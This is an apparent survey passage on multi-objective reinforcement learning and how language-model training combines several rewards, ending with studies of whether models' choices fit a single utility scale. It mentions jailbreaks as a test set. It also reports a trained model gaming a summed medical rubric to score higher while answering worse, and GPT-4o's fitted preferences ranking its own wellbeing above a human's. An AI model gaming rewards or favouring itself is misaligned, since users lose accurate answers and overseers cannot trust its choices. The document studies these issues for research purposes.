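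The agent can instead learn a set of policies and choose among them later. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent that watches how a user reacts to each action. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologizes, revises its model of the user's preferences and switches, without retraining, to a policy that fits them better.

To learn such a set, researchers can train a separate network for each tradeoff or a single network that takes the tradeoff weights as an input. Štafa and colleagues compared their single network with an older method that trains 6 to 15 policies. Their network used 1 million steps of experience per task, compared with 12 to 120 million for the older method, and its solutions scored about 35% higher on *hypervolume*, a common measure of quality. Much of the gain came from changes to the network and its training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing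 one network.

Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that a set of policies dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With a reference point of (0, 0), the three policies have a hypervolume of 4 × 4 = 16, all of it from the compromise. Another common measure averages the best weighted score available over all possible weights. It is 7.5 with or without the compromise, because the compromise never has the highest weighted sum. A researcher who reported only this second measure would not notice that an algorithm had missed the compromise.

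Vamplew and colleagues say that most multi-objective algorithms are efficient for only a few aims, and that most studies use two to four aims. Little evidence exists about agents whose priorities keep changing. None of the studies that *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reviewed had a single agent that revises its tradeoffs between aims, between present and future, and between risk and reward throughout a continuing lifetime.

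### Separate values that the agent adds up

Some agents keep values apart but always maximize their sum. This is called *reward decomposition*, and the fruit-eating program with ten heads was an example. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, applied it to robots that pick up objects. One head predicted the reward for completing the task, the other a reward for gripping well, and the robot's gripper learned from the sum of the two. Compared with an earlier system, success rose from 60% to 80% with a tennis ball, from 60% to 90% with a banana and from 0% to 55% with a metal pot. But the new system also changed how the arm and gripper learned together, so the separate heads may explain only part of the gain.

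*Successor features* achieve a similar separation by predicting events instead of rewards. They extend the successor representation, but predict a few chosen features of what happens rather than visits to every state. If φ lists the features at each step, the agent learns

ψ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = w·φ, then Q(s, a) = w·ψ(s, a). Suppose a robot expects 0.9 deliveries and 0.3 bumps from the short route, and 0.7 deliveries and 0.05 bumps from the long route. With 10 points for a delivery and −5 for a bump, the short route scores 7.5 and the long route 6.75. If the owner raises the bump penalty to 20, the scores become 3 and 6, and the robot immediately switches to the long route. *VaDar* (2026) shows that a network with one value per subgoal can be understood as a special case of this, where each feature is performance on one subgoal.

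Reweighting only re-evaluates behaviour the robot has already learned. A robot that has learned only to rush can work out that rushing is worth 0 to an owner who cares only about safety, but it still won't know how to creep. It can adapt immediately only if it has also learned a safer policy.

Štafa and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of whether learning separate values makes the total easier to learn when the weights on an agent's aims never change. In one version of their agent, the network predicted a value for each aim and then applied the weights, while in the other it predicted the weighted total directly. The two versions performed almost identically across seven tasks with ten runs each.

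This contrasts with the fruit experiment, where separate training signals helped a great deal. Li and colleagues suggest that each reward should depend on a small and mostly separate part of the state, which may explain the difference. Each fruit head had to track only one location, whereas a walking robot's speed and energy use both depend on how its whole body moves. The fruit program also had ten reward components, while the walking robots had only two or three aims.

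Results from other settings are more favourable to separate values. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trained an image generator on three rewards and found that separate value heads did better on all three than one shared head. The paper suggests that separate heads reduce interference between rewards with different scales and meanings. In *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026), splitting a scalar value raised the final reward from 6.7 to between 82 and 89, but the method split the value by parts of the action rather than by aims. It helped because a strong signal about one part of the action had been masking a weak signal about another, which can happen even with only one aim.

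### Agents made of modules

Designers can separate an agent's aims further by giving each aim its own network and reward. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares such an agent with a single-value agent. Both agents moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place, and had to keep four internal levels near a target of 5. The levels started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 per step. If an agent stayed beside one resource, the corresponding level rose while the others fell.

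The single-value agent had one network and one reward, based on all four needs. The modular agent had four smaller networks, or modules, each rewarded for meeting one need. Both agents had about 1.09 million trainable parameters, and every module received the same inputs as the single network. The modular agent added its modules' Q-values for each direction and moved in the direction with the highest total. Each agent ran for 30,000 steps without a restart, and the researchers ran the main comparison 50 times.

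The single-value agent did better when it spent more time moving at random early on, but the modular agent matched or beat the best single-value agents with almost no random movement. Dulberg and colleagues think the modules explore for one another. When the module for one need leads the agent to the resource for that need, the other three modules learn about a place they wouldn't have led it to. The modular agent also reached stable levels sooner.

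Halfway through, the researchers fixed one of the levels at 20, a value neither agent had experienced. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady. The single-value agent's other levels were badly disturbed and didn't clearly recover.

A difference between the two rewards may explain part of this result. If d₁ to d₄ are the distances of the four levels from their targets, the single-value agent earned reward by reducing

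√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

whereas each module earned reward by reducing its own d². Suppose one need improves from a distance of 1 to 0 while the others are on target. Both agents then earn 1. After the change, the fixed level is 15 away from its target. If it stays in the formula, as the published equation implies, the same improvement earns the single-value agent only √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002, while the module still earns 1. The single-value agent may have failed to recover because it had almost no feedback about its other needs. A fairer opponent would be a single-value agent that earned the sum of the four modules' rewards.

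A follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested modular agents in a wider range of environments. The agents again explored without extra randomness, coped better with change, and still met their needs well as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes these advantages to exploration and to more efficient representations.

The main drawback of modularity is that the modules must be coordinated. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes the modules as competing to select an action. In the 2022 experiment, the agent chose a move by adding the modules' Q-values, so it still compared moves on a single scale. Adding makes sense only if the modules use comparable units, since a module with larger rewards would otherwise dominate. This problem didn't arise in the experiment because all four needs had the same target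 and starting level.

Ordinary Q-learning causes a subtler problem because it updates each module as if that module will control the next move. Suppose a speed module and a safety module approach a junction where the agent can rush, creep or compromise. The speed module assigns 10 to rushing and the safety module assigns 10 to creeping, so their values for the junction add up to 20. But no policy there earns more than 10 in total. The agent might therefore head for the junction instead of taking a certain reward of 6 for speed and 6 for safety, which is worth 12. An agent that learns a vector Q-value avoids this error if it uses the same next action a′ for every aim. Dulberg and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5, which limits how far such errors spread, but tasks that need longer planning would be more exposed to them.

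An agent can combine its modules by voting or bargaining instead of adding their values, but Hayes and colleagues warn against treating aims as if they were people. One aim may matter far more to the user than another, and a bargain between modules doesn't account for this. It can even produce a policy that does worse on every aim than some other policy. Dulberg and colleagues suggest training another agent to adjust the weight on each module as circumstances change.

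In *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, Staples (2026) tested a related learned arbiter in a simulated animal that had to reach food while avoiding obstacles and a predator. Four controllers each proposed a movement, and the arbiter learned to give nearly all the weight to one of them at a time. This matters because blending the proposals can steer the animal straight into an obstacle when one controller tries to pass it on the left and another on the right.

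After training, the modular controller's return averaged −2,799 over six runs, compared with −3,778 over six runs for a single network with memory and a similar number of parameters. The modular controller's results varied more from run to run. The difference between the averages is about twice its standard error, so the evidence for an advantage is modest. The modular controller learned from one combined reward and estimated one overall value, so any advantage came from dividing up control, not from keeping values apart.

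## How language model training combines several rewards

A simulated robot earns reward by fixed rules, but no such rule defines a good answer to a question, so developers train language models on scores from people, other models or automatic checks. These scores may cover helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, correctness and length. Most training methods combine them into one number per answer before updating the model.

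### One score from many judgements

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a language model that gives each answer a single score r. The usual training method assumes the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

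If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, about 73% of raters should prefer A. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that score highly.

The formula does not represent why a rater chose one answer over another. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two separate sets of comparisons. Raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in one set and judged harmlessness in the other, so neither set measured honesty separately. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, and reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other.

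In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained a single reward model on both sets and tested it on *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into answering a request it should refuse.

| Training comparisons | Scores the harmful answer above the safe one | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
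| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model judged helpfulness fairly well, but it preferred the harmful answer on a quarter of the jailbreaks. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to merging two competing aims, since harmful answers to these prompts are usually more helpful.

Disagreement among raters causes a similar problem. Suppose a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and 20% of them have low incomes. Information about grants is worth 10 to each of these students and −1 to each of the others, whose time it wastes. On average, including it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80% of raters prefer the answer without it. The model learns how many raters prefer an answer but not how much it matters to them, so it scores the answer without grant information higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

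Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. With unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that each answer wins. They also prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that pairwise choices are not enough to identify the different types of rater, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers. If raters also use the scale differently, a reward model trained on their pooled ratings fits an average rater who, as *PEBS* (2026) points out, matches no actual person.

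A reward model can show that its raters disagreed. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to predict a range of scores for each answer. When they ranked answers by the average of the range, the harmful answer ranked higher on 32.1% of jailbreaks. Ranking by the bottom of the range cut this to 13.4%, while agreement about helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The range shows that aims conflict without anyone having labelled the conflict, but it doesn't show which aims they are.

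### Constraints and mixtures

If developers know which aim each comparison was about, they can train a separate score for each aim. *Pragma-VL* (2026) reports that a reward model with separate outputs for helpfulness and safety predicted preferences more accurately than one with a single output. To train the chatbot, the method still combined the two outputs into a weighted total.

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. They then trained the chatbot to maximize average helpfulness while keeping average cost below a limit. Its training reward was helpfulness − λ × cost, where the weight λ rose when average cost was above the limit and fell when it was below.

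Suppose the limit on average cost is 0, and a chatbot is trained to maximize helpfulness minus λ times cost. It can give a bold answer, with helpfulness 5 and cost 2, or a careful one, with helpfulness 3 and cost −1. At λ = 0.5, the bold answer scores 4 and the careful one 3.5, so the chatbot favors the bold answer, exceeds the limit, and λ rises. At λ = 1, the careful answer scores 4 and the bold one 3. The two tie at λ = 2/3, where the chatbot could meet the limit exactly by giving the bold answer a third of the time. The developers choose the limit instead of λ, but at any moment the chatbot still learns from a weighted sum. Because the limit applies to the average, individual answers can exceed it.

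*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) sets similar limits without separate reward models. It trains directly on pairwise preferences, maximizing one objective while keeping the others above a minimum. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, object that constrained training is often unstable.

Vamplew and colleagues describe another approach, by Ramé and colleagues, that makes one copy of a pretrained model for each aim, trains each copy on its own reward, and then averages their parameters. If a parameter is 0.2 in the copy trained to be helpful and 0.6 in the copy trained to be harmless, an equal mixture sets it to 0.4. Users can change the mixture without retraining, but the mixed network itself has not been trained on either reward, so an equal mixture may not behave halfway between the two copies.

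Liang and colleagues mix outputs instead of parameters. Their method, PRISM, uses one network for several policies and switches between them with a short learned prefix. Each reward has its own policy, and another policy is trained to produce answers that fail on any aim. To choose each word, PRISM adds the reward policies' scores for every possible next word, using adjustable weights, and subtracts the failure policy's scores.

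### Adding up a rubric

Many tasks have no checkable answer, so developers use an AI judge to grade each response against a *rubric*, a list of criteria for that prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the reward is the total weight of the criteria a response meets, divided by the total weight of all criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

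Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. In a test on 1,000 medical conversations, a model trained this way scored 35.9%, while one trained on ratings from a judge without a rubric scored 23.9%. The single rating also did better overall than the weighted sum, which suggests that rubrics helped mainly by giving the judge criteria to apply, not by keeping those criteria separate.

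When a reward is a weighted sum of criteria, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion, "send the patient to hospital", with a weight of 1.0, and four optional ones, such as a reminder to drink water, with a weight of 0.3 each. An answer that meets only the essential criterion scores 1.0/2.2 = 0.45, and one that meets only the four optional criteria scores 1.2/2.2 = 0.55.

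*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this pattern in medical training. After training with a summed rubric, the small model Qwen3-4B rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed checklists but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physicians' separate criteria for whether an answer gets the main decision right. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

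Length alone doesn't explain the fall, because shortening the answers by 42% left the physicians' score unchanged. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version also gave each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained this way scored 35.0 on the checklists and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Credit is still added across groups, so meeting one group's criteria can make up for failing another's.

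Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead treat the criteria as evidence about a single underlying quality. Their method scored 1.7 points higher than a standard baseline across four sets of rubrics. This approach suits criteria that measure the same quality, but a correct referral and a reminder to drink water may measure different ones.

### What normalization erases

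Even a well-chosen sum can lose information at the next step. A common training algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. It needs no learned value estimate, unlike Q-learning. Each answer's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages it, is

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

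When developers train a language model with several rewards, they usually add the rewards together first. For example, Kimi k1.5's developers added a weighted length reward to its other rewards, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out a flaw in adding rewards before normalizing them. Suppose an answer can earn 1 for correctness and 1 for format, and the model writes two answers. If their totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average and standard deviation both double, so the advantages are the same. The model therefore learns no more from an answer that meets both aims than from one that meets only one.

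GDPO normalizes each reward within the group before adding:

| Totals of the two answers | Add, then normalize | Normalize, then add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

A final rescaling across all prompts in the batch preserves the difference between the rows.

GDPO still combines the advantages from different rewards into one number per answer, so they can still cancel out. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers that each total 1, because two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. The answers' advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward, and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second. With equal weights, each answer's combined advantage is 0, as it is under GRPO, although Liu and colleagues say GDPO preserves the difference between the answers.

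Normalizing each reward before adding them together can also erase the priorities developers set. Suppose correctness is worth 1 and neat formatting 0.1, and the model writes one correct but messy answer and one wrong but neat answer. The totals are 1 and 0.1, so GRPO encourages the correct answer. If GDPO normalizes these rewards without weights, formatting counts as much as correctness and both advantages are 0. To keep correctness more important, developers have to apply the weights after normalizing.

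Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming:

- **Tool use.** Qwen2.5-1.5B's average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% and 76.3%.
- **Mathematics.** Three models earned rewards for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Across five tests per model, GDPO was more accurate in 10 of 15 cases and GRPO in 4, with one tie. GDPO broke the length limit less often in all 15.
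- **Programming.** With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods passed similar numbers of tests, but GDPO's programs failed to run slightly less often.

GDPO's largest advantage over GRPO in mathematics was on AIME, a set of competition problems. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B solved 29.8% of them before this training, 29.4% after training with GDPO, and 23.1% after training with GRPO. GDPO limited the damage from the length reward but did not make the model better at these problems.

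Halving the weight on the length reward had little effect, because models learn to give short answers much more easily than correct ones. Changing the reward itself helped more. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, the larger DeepSeek-R1-7B, trained with GDPO, solved 57.7% of AIME problems, up from 53.1% and above the 55.4% it solved before this training. But 12.3% of its answers exceeded the length limit, up from 0.2%.

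### Summed and separate rewards compared

Later studies compared GRPO and GDPO with methods that combine the rewards at a later stage. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate *gradient*, or direction of change in the model's parameters, for each reward and removes the parts that conflict, much as the robot method for resolving gradient conflicts does. If two gradients point in broadly the same direction but one is much longer, ORPG reduces the imbalance so that the longer one doesn't dominate. This balancing contributed more to the results than removing conflicts did.

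The last column of the table is ORPG for the first two rows and PRISM for the others. The science scores average correct format, correct answers and both together over two sets of questions.

| Model and test | GRPO on the sum | GDPO | Later combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, helpfulness | 5.11 | 5.17 | 5.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmlessness | 6.41 | 6.44 | 6.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, science | 41.4 | 45.0 | 62.7 |
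| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 63.2 | 63.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | 68.7 | 68.0 | 69.3 |

GDPO does slightly better than a plain sum in three of the five rows and slightly worse in a fourth. Its lead on harmlessness is smaller than the variation between training runs. The later methods do better, but each result comes from the team that designed the winning method. PRISM's 71.3 looks like an error, since Liang and colleagues' published component scores average 65.9. PRISM's large gain on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B came mostly from format. On the harder set of questions, 81% of its answers had the right format, compared with 26% under GDPO, while accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%.

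*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practitioners' logs, records four failed attempts to beat a single reward with variants of GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately. The single reward gave credit for secondary aims only when the answer was correct. According to the logs, separate normalization diluted the signal about correctness. One variant was unstable and another ran out of memory, so not every failure is evidence against normalizing rewards separately.

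### What the trained model represents

Training a model on several rewards does not necessarily give it a separate representation of each. GDPO gives the model one advantage per answer, and ORPG adds its gradients together before updating shared parameters. A model could satisfy both rewards by learning a single direction for "answers that score well". Conversely, a model trained on a sum of rewards might track helpfulness and harm separately, because predicting the sum requires both.

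In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked for such representations in 54 small reward models. They trained some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both, and each model produced a single score. They identified the neurons most active on each kind of data. About half of these neurons were the same in the helpful and harmless models, compared with the 30% expected by chance.

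In the models trained on both aims, switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons specific to one aim lowered it by about a point at most. The researchers also copied the shared neurons' activity from the single-aim models into the combined ones. On harmlessness tests, activity from the helpful and harmless models tended to push accuracy in opposite directions, but on helpfulness tests this effect was close to zero. The combined models therefore produced a single score without merging the two aims into a single internal representation, though the representations overlapped. These results are for reward models, not for chatbots trained on their scores.

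Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six training algorithms to three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, then used linear probes on the models' internal activations to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. Some algorithms made the answers easier for the probes to distinguish and others made them harder, and the same algorithm changed different model families in different ways internally. The study didn't vary the number of rewards. To isolate the effect of using several rewards, researchers would have to train some copies of a model on summed rewards and others on separate rewards, match them for performance, and then test whether steering one aim leaves the other unchanged.

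## Whether a language model's choices fit one utility scale

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes, then check whether giving each outcome a single number, its utility, predicts the model's choices. Because the utilities are fitted to those choices, a good fit shows only that the model chooses as if it had a single scale. A poor fit is harder to interpret because it could result from random variation, sensitivity to how the researchers present the question, or several values that the model doesn't combine.

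### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The model had to pick one by answering "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

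They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the juice experiments. Suppose the fit gives a horse a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, a kayak 0.2 and 0.8, and $10 a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The fit then predicts that the language model will choose the horse over the kayak 79% of the time, the kayak over $10 about 70% of the time, and the horse over $10 92% of the time, even if nobody has asked it to choose between those last two.

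The real test is predicting choices on held-out pairs, which were not used to fit the utilities. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, using choices on 8,965 pairs, about 7% of all possible pairs. On the held-out pairs, the utilities predicted GPT-4o's preferred outcome 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random. The fit was better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models. Larger models also assigned gambles utilities closer to the average utility of the possible results.

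*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found the same decline in cycles when choices had consequences. The 20 models it tested chose between tasks or questions and then had to start on the one they picked.

These results rule out random answering, but the 92% figure is weaker evidence for a single scale than it seems. On a finite list, a utility function can match even a lexicographic rule. Many random pairs are also easy to rank. For example, one outcome on the list is an asteroid that devastates the Earth, which almost any set of values would rank below a kayak. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that utilities can represent absolute moral prohibitions only by using infinite values.

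Forced choices also hide preferential gaps. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as indifference, and averaging over the two orders improved the fit for many models. But a model with a preferential gap might also answer "A" every time. Raising the offer to $3,100 would help separate these cases, because an indifferent model would then prefer the money, while a model with a preferential gap might still have no preference.

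Models may fail to recognize that options are incomparable even when they are allowed to say that they can't decide. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models on bundles of goods that a given set of preferences left incomparable. The models almost never recognized the incomparability and tended to fall back on a lexicographic rule, although they correctly answered every matched question that had a definite answer.

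### Exchange rates between lives

To compare quantities of different goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities of N units of each good X:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

"Utility Engineering" reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Suppose utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, with a slope of 0.5 for both countries, and the Japanese curve is 1.15 higher. One Japanese life then has the same utility as N American lives when 0.5 ln(N) = 1.15, so N is about 10. This rate is very sensitive to the gap between the curves. It would be 5.5 if the true gap were 0.85, and 18 if the true gap were 1.45.

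GPT-4o's answers also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, it may answer that it does not prefer one country's people to another's. The exchange rate comes from curves fitted to many separate answers, not from a trade that GPT-4o made or endorsed. Mazeika has since said that the rates come much closer to 1 when models reason before answering.

GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, or put the questions after long software engineering logs. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the context a model is deployed in changes how it ranks countries. The stability that Mazeika and colleagues found therefore doesn't show that a model has the same exchange rate in every job.

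### Improving one option step by step

A stricter test changes the options themselves. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built 100 "ladders", each of which varies one valued property of an outcome over seven steps. The fourth step is an outcome from Mazeika and colleagues' list. A separate model, GPT-5.5, checked that each ladder ran from worse to better.

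Ajayi and colleagues compared every step with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times each, which gave 3,000 seven-point curves per model. A curve passes if the model chooses each step at least as often as the step below it. For example, win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90 fail because the rate drops from 0.50 to 0.48 at the fifth step. The table gives the share of curves that passed for the six models tested both with and without reasoning.

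| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning raised the score in five of the six models and lowered it in GLM-4.5. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions, so size didn't reliably predict the score. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average, so the failures don't come from misunderstanding the ladders.

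A high score doesn't always mean coherent values. If a model chooses the comparison outcome over every step, the win rate is 0 throughout and the curve still passes. Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the table, but its average curves were nearly flat, and it had the smallest share of curves with a statistically reliable trend. It may have strongly preferred one outcome to the other, or given one kind of outcome absolute priority.

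The test can also be too strict, because a curve fails if it dips even slightly at a single step. Suppose a model's true chance of choosing an outcome rises from 50% to 55% between two steps. With 20 independent trials at each step, the observed rate would fall about a third of the time. Ajayi and colleagues removed most of this randomness by setting the models' temperature to 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer each time. But the wording differs at every step, and when two outcomes are nearly tied, a slight change in wording can flip the answer.

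Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures can't be simple noise because they cluster by topic. In answers given without reasoning, 68% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 38% of those about personal freedom. This argument is weak because noise produces more reversals where options are close in value, so it could also cause failures to cluster by topic. The comparison also uses only four ladders for life and species and three for personal freedom.

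### Putting a price on someone else's preferences

Some software asks a language model how much a person would pay for various things, then uses the answers to choose on that person's behalf. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether one utility function, measured in dollars, could reproduce such answers. The models were judging the preferences of a person described in the prompt, so the study tests whether a model can apply one scale consistently, not whether it has one of its own.

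The researchers asked for the same information in two ways. Suppose flight A costs $300 and flight B costs $350, and the model estimates that the person would pay at most $400 for A and $500 for B. The person would come out $100 ahead with A and $150 ahead with B, so B could cost $50 more before the two were equally good. If the model, when asked directly, answers that B would have to be $20 cheaper to match A, its two answers differ by $70 and favour different flights.

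Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each. They gave every item its own dollar value, choosing the values that best fit the answers without assuming which features mattered. Even so, five models failed the consistency test for all nine combinations of domain and described person, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed it for four. The typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

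The two ways of asking produced measurably different answers in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but clearly favoured opposite options in only 2% to 12.5%. A utility function fitted to one kind of answer would therefore usually rank the options as the other kind does, but would often get the size of the difference wrong. People's stated prices also depend on how a question is framed, and Ford and colleagues didn't test whether people would be more consistent than the models.

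### Noise, context or plural values

These failures could have several causes, which predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Pattern that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Noise around one scale | Reversals cluster among near ties and disappear as researchers average more answers |
| Dependence on context | The same pair gets different answers in different settings, and each answer is stable when repeated |
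| Plural values that the model doesn't combine | Small improvements to either option leave the choice unsettled over a wide range |

Noise can't explain the inconsistent prices. Ford and colleagues separated out the variation between repeated calls and still found plenty of disagreement that would remain however many calls they made. The answers depended on the form of the question, which is a kind of context.

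Other experiments change the context more directly. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) asked models to choose between a premium product and an alternative. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure instead of practical use. A single scale could allow for this by counting the occasion as part of the outcome, since a luxury may be worth more as a treat. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in one-off questions than in strategic games, which is harder to reconcile with a single scale.

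The dips on the ladders, where a model chooses an option less often after it is improved, don't fit one utility scale, but they aren't evidence of several values either. Suppose a model has two utility functions and consults one of them at random for each question. If option A beats B under the first function and loses under the second, the model chooses A half the time. Improving A raises its score under both functions, so the model should now choose A at least half the time. A model with a preferential gap might pick A over B on one occasion and B over the improved A on another, because it has no preference to guide either choice. But it has no reason to choose A less often after the improvement. If the model strictly prefers A to B, transitivity requires it to prefer the improved A to B too.

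The dips therefore count equally against a single scale and an orderly set of several values, and noise or sensitivity to wording explains them better. A win rate that stays near 50% while an option is clearly improved several times would be evidence for plural values, because a noisy single scale would produce a gradual rise. A win rate that stays near 0% or 100% doesn't distinguish plural values from a single scale, because one option may be far better than the other.

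### Choosing an outcome and working for it

Utilities that fit a model's choices well may not affect anything besides the answers used to estimate them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. Each comparison paired an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking with one from the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

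| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Request for special effort against no such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility didn't strengthen it, and neither did reasoning, which the researchers tried on the essays. The models were capable of better work, since direct requests for effort improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The sponsor also had some effect, because the models did worse work for harmful causes. But Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this effect may come from safety training rather than the fitted utilities.

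Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted preferences are not desires that motivate behaviour, and that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The experiment supports this for effort on writing tasks, but effort differs from choice. A conscientious translator may favour one charity and still translate equally well for others. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

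Models do show preferences when they choose their own work. Wang and colleagues found that models were more likely to take the shorter of two tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Some evidence suggests that preferences also affect effort. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task earned a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money.

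## Single directions in language models that track value

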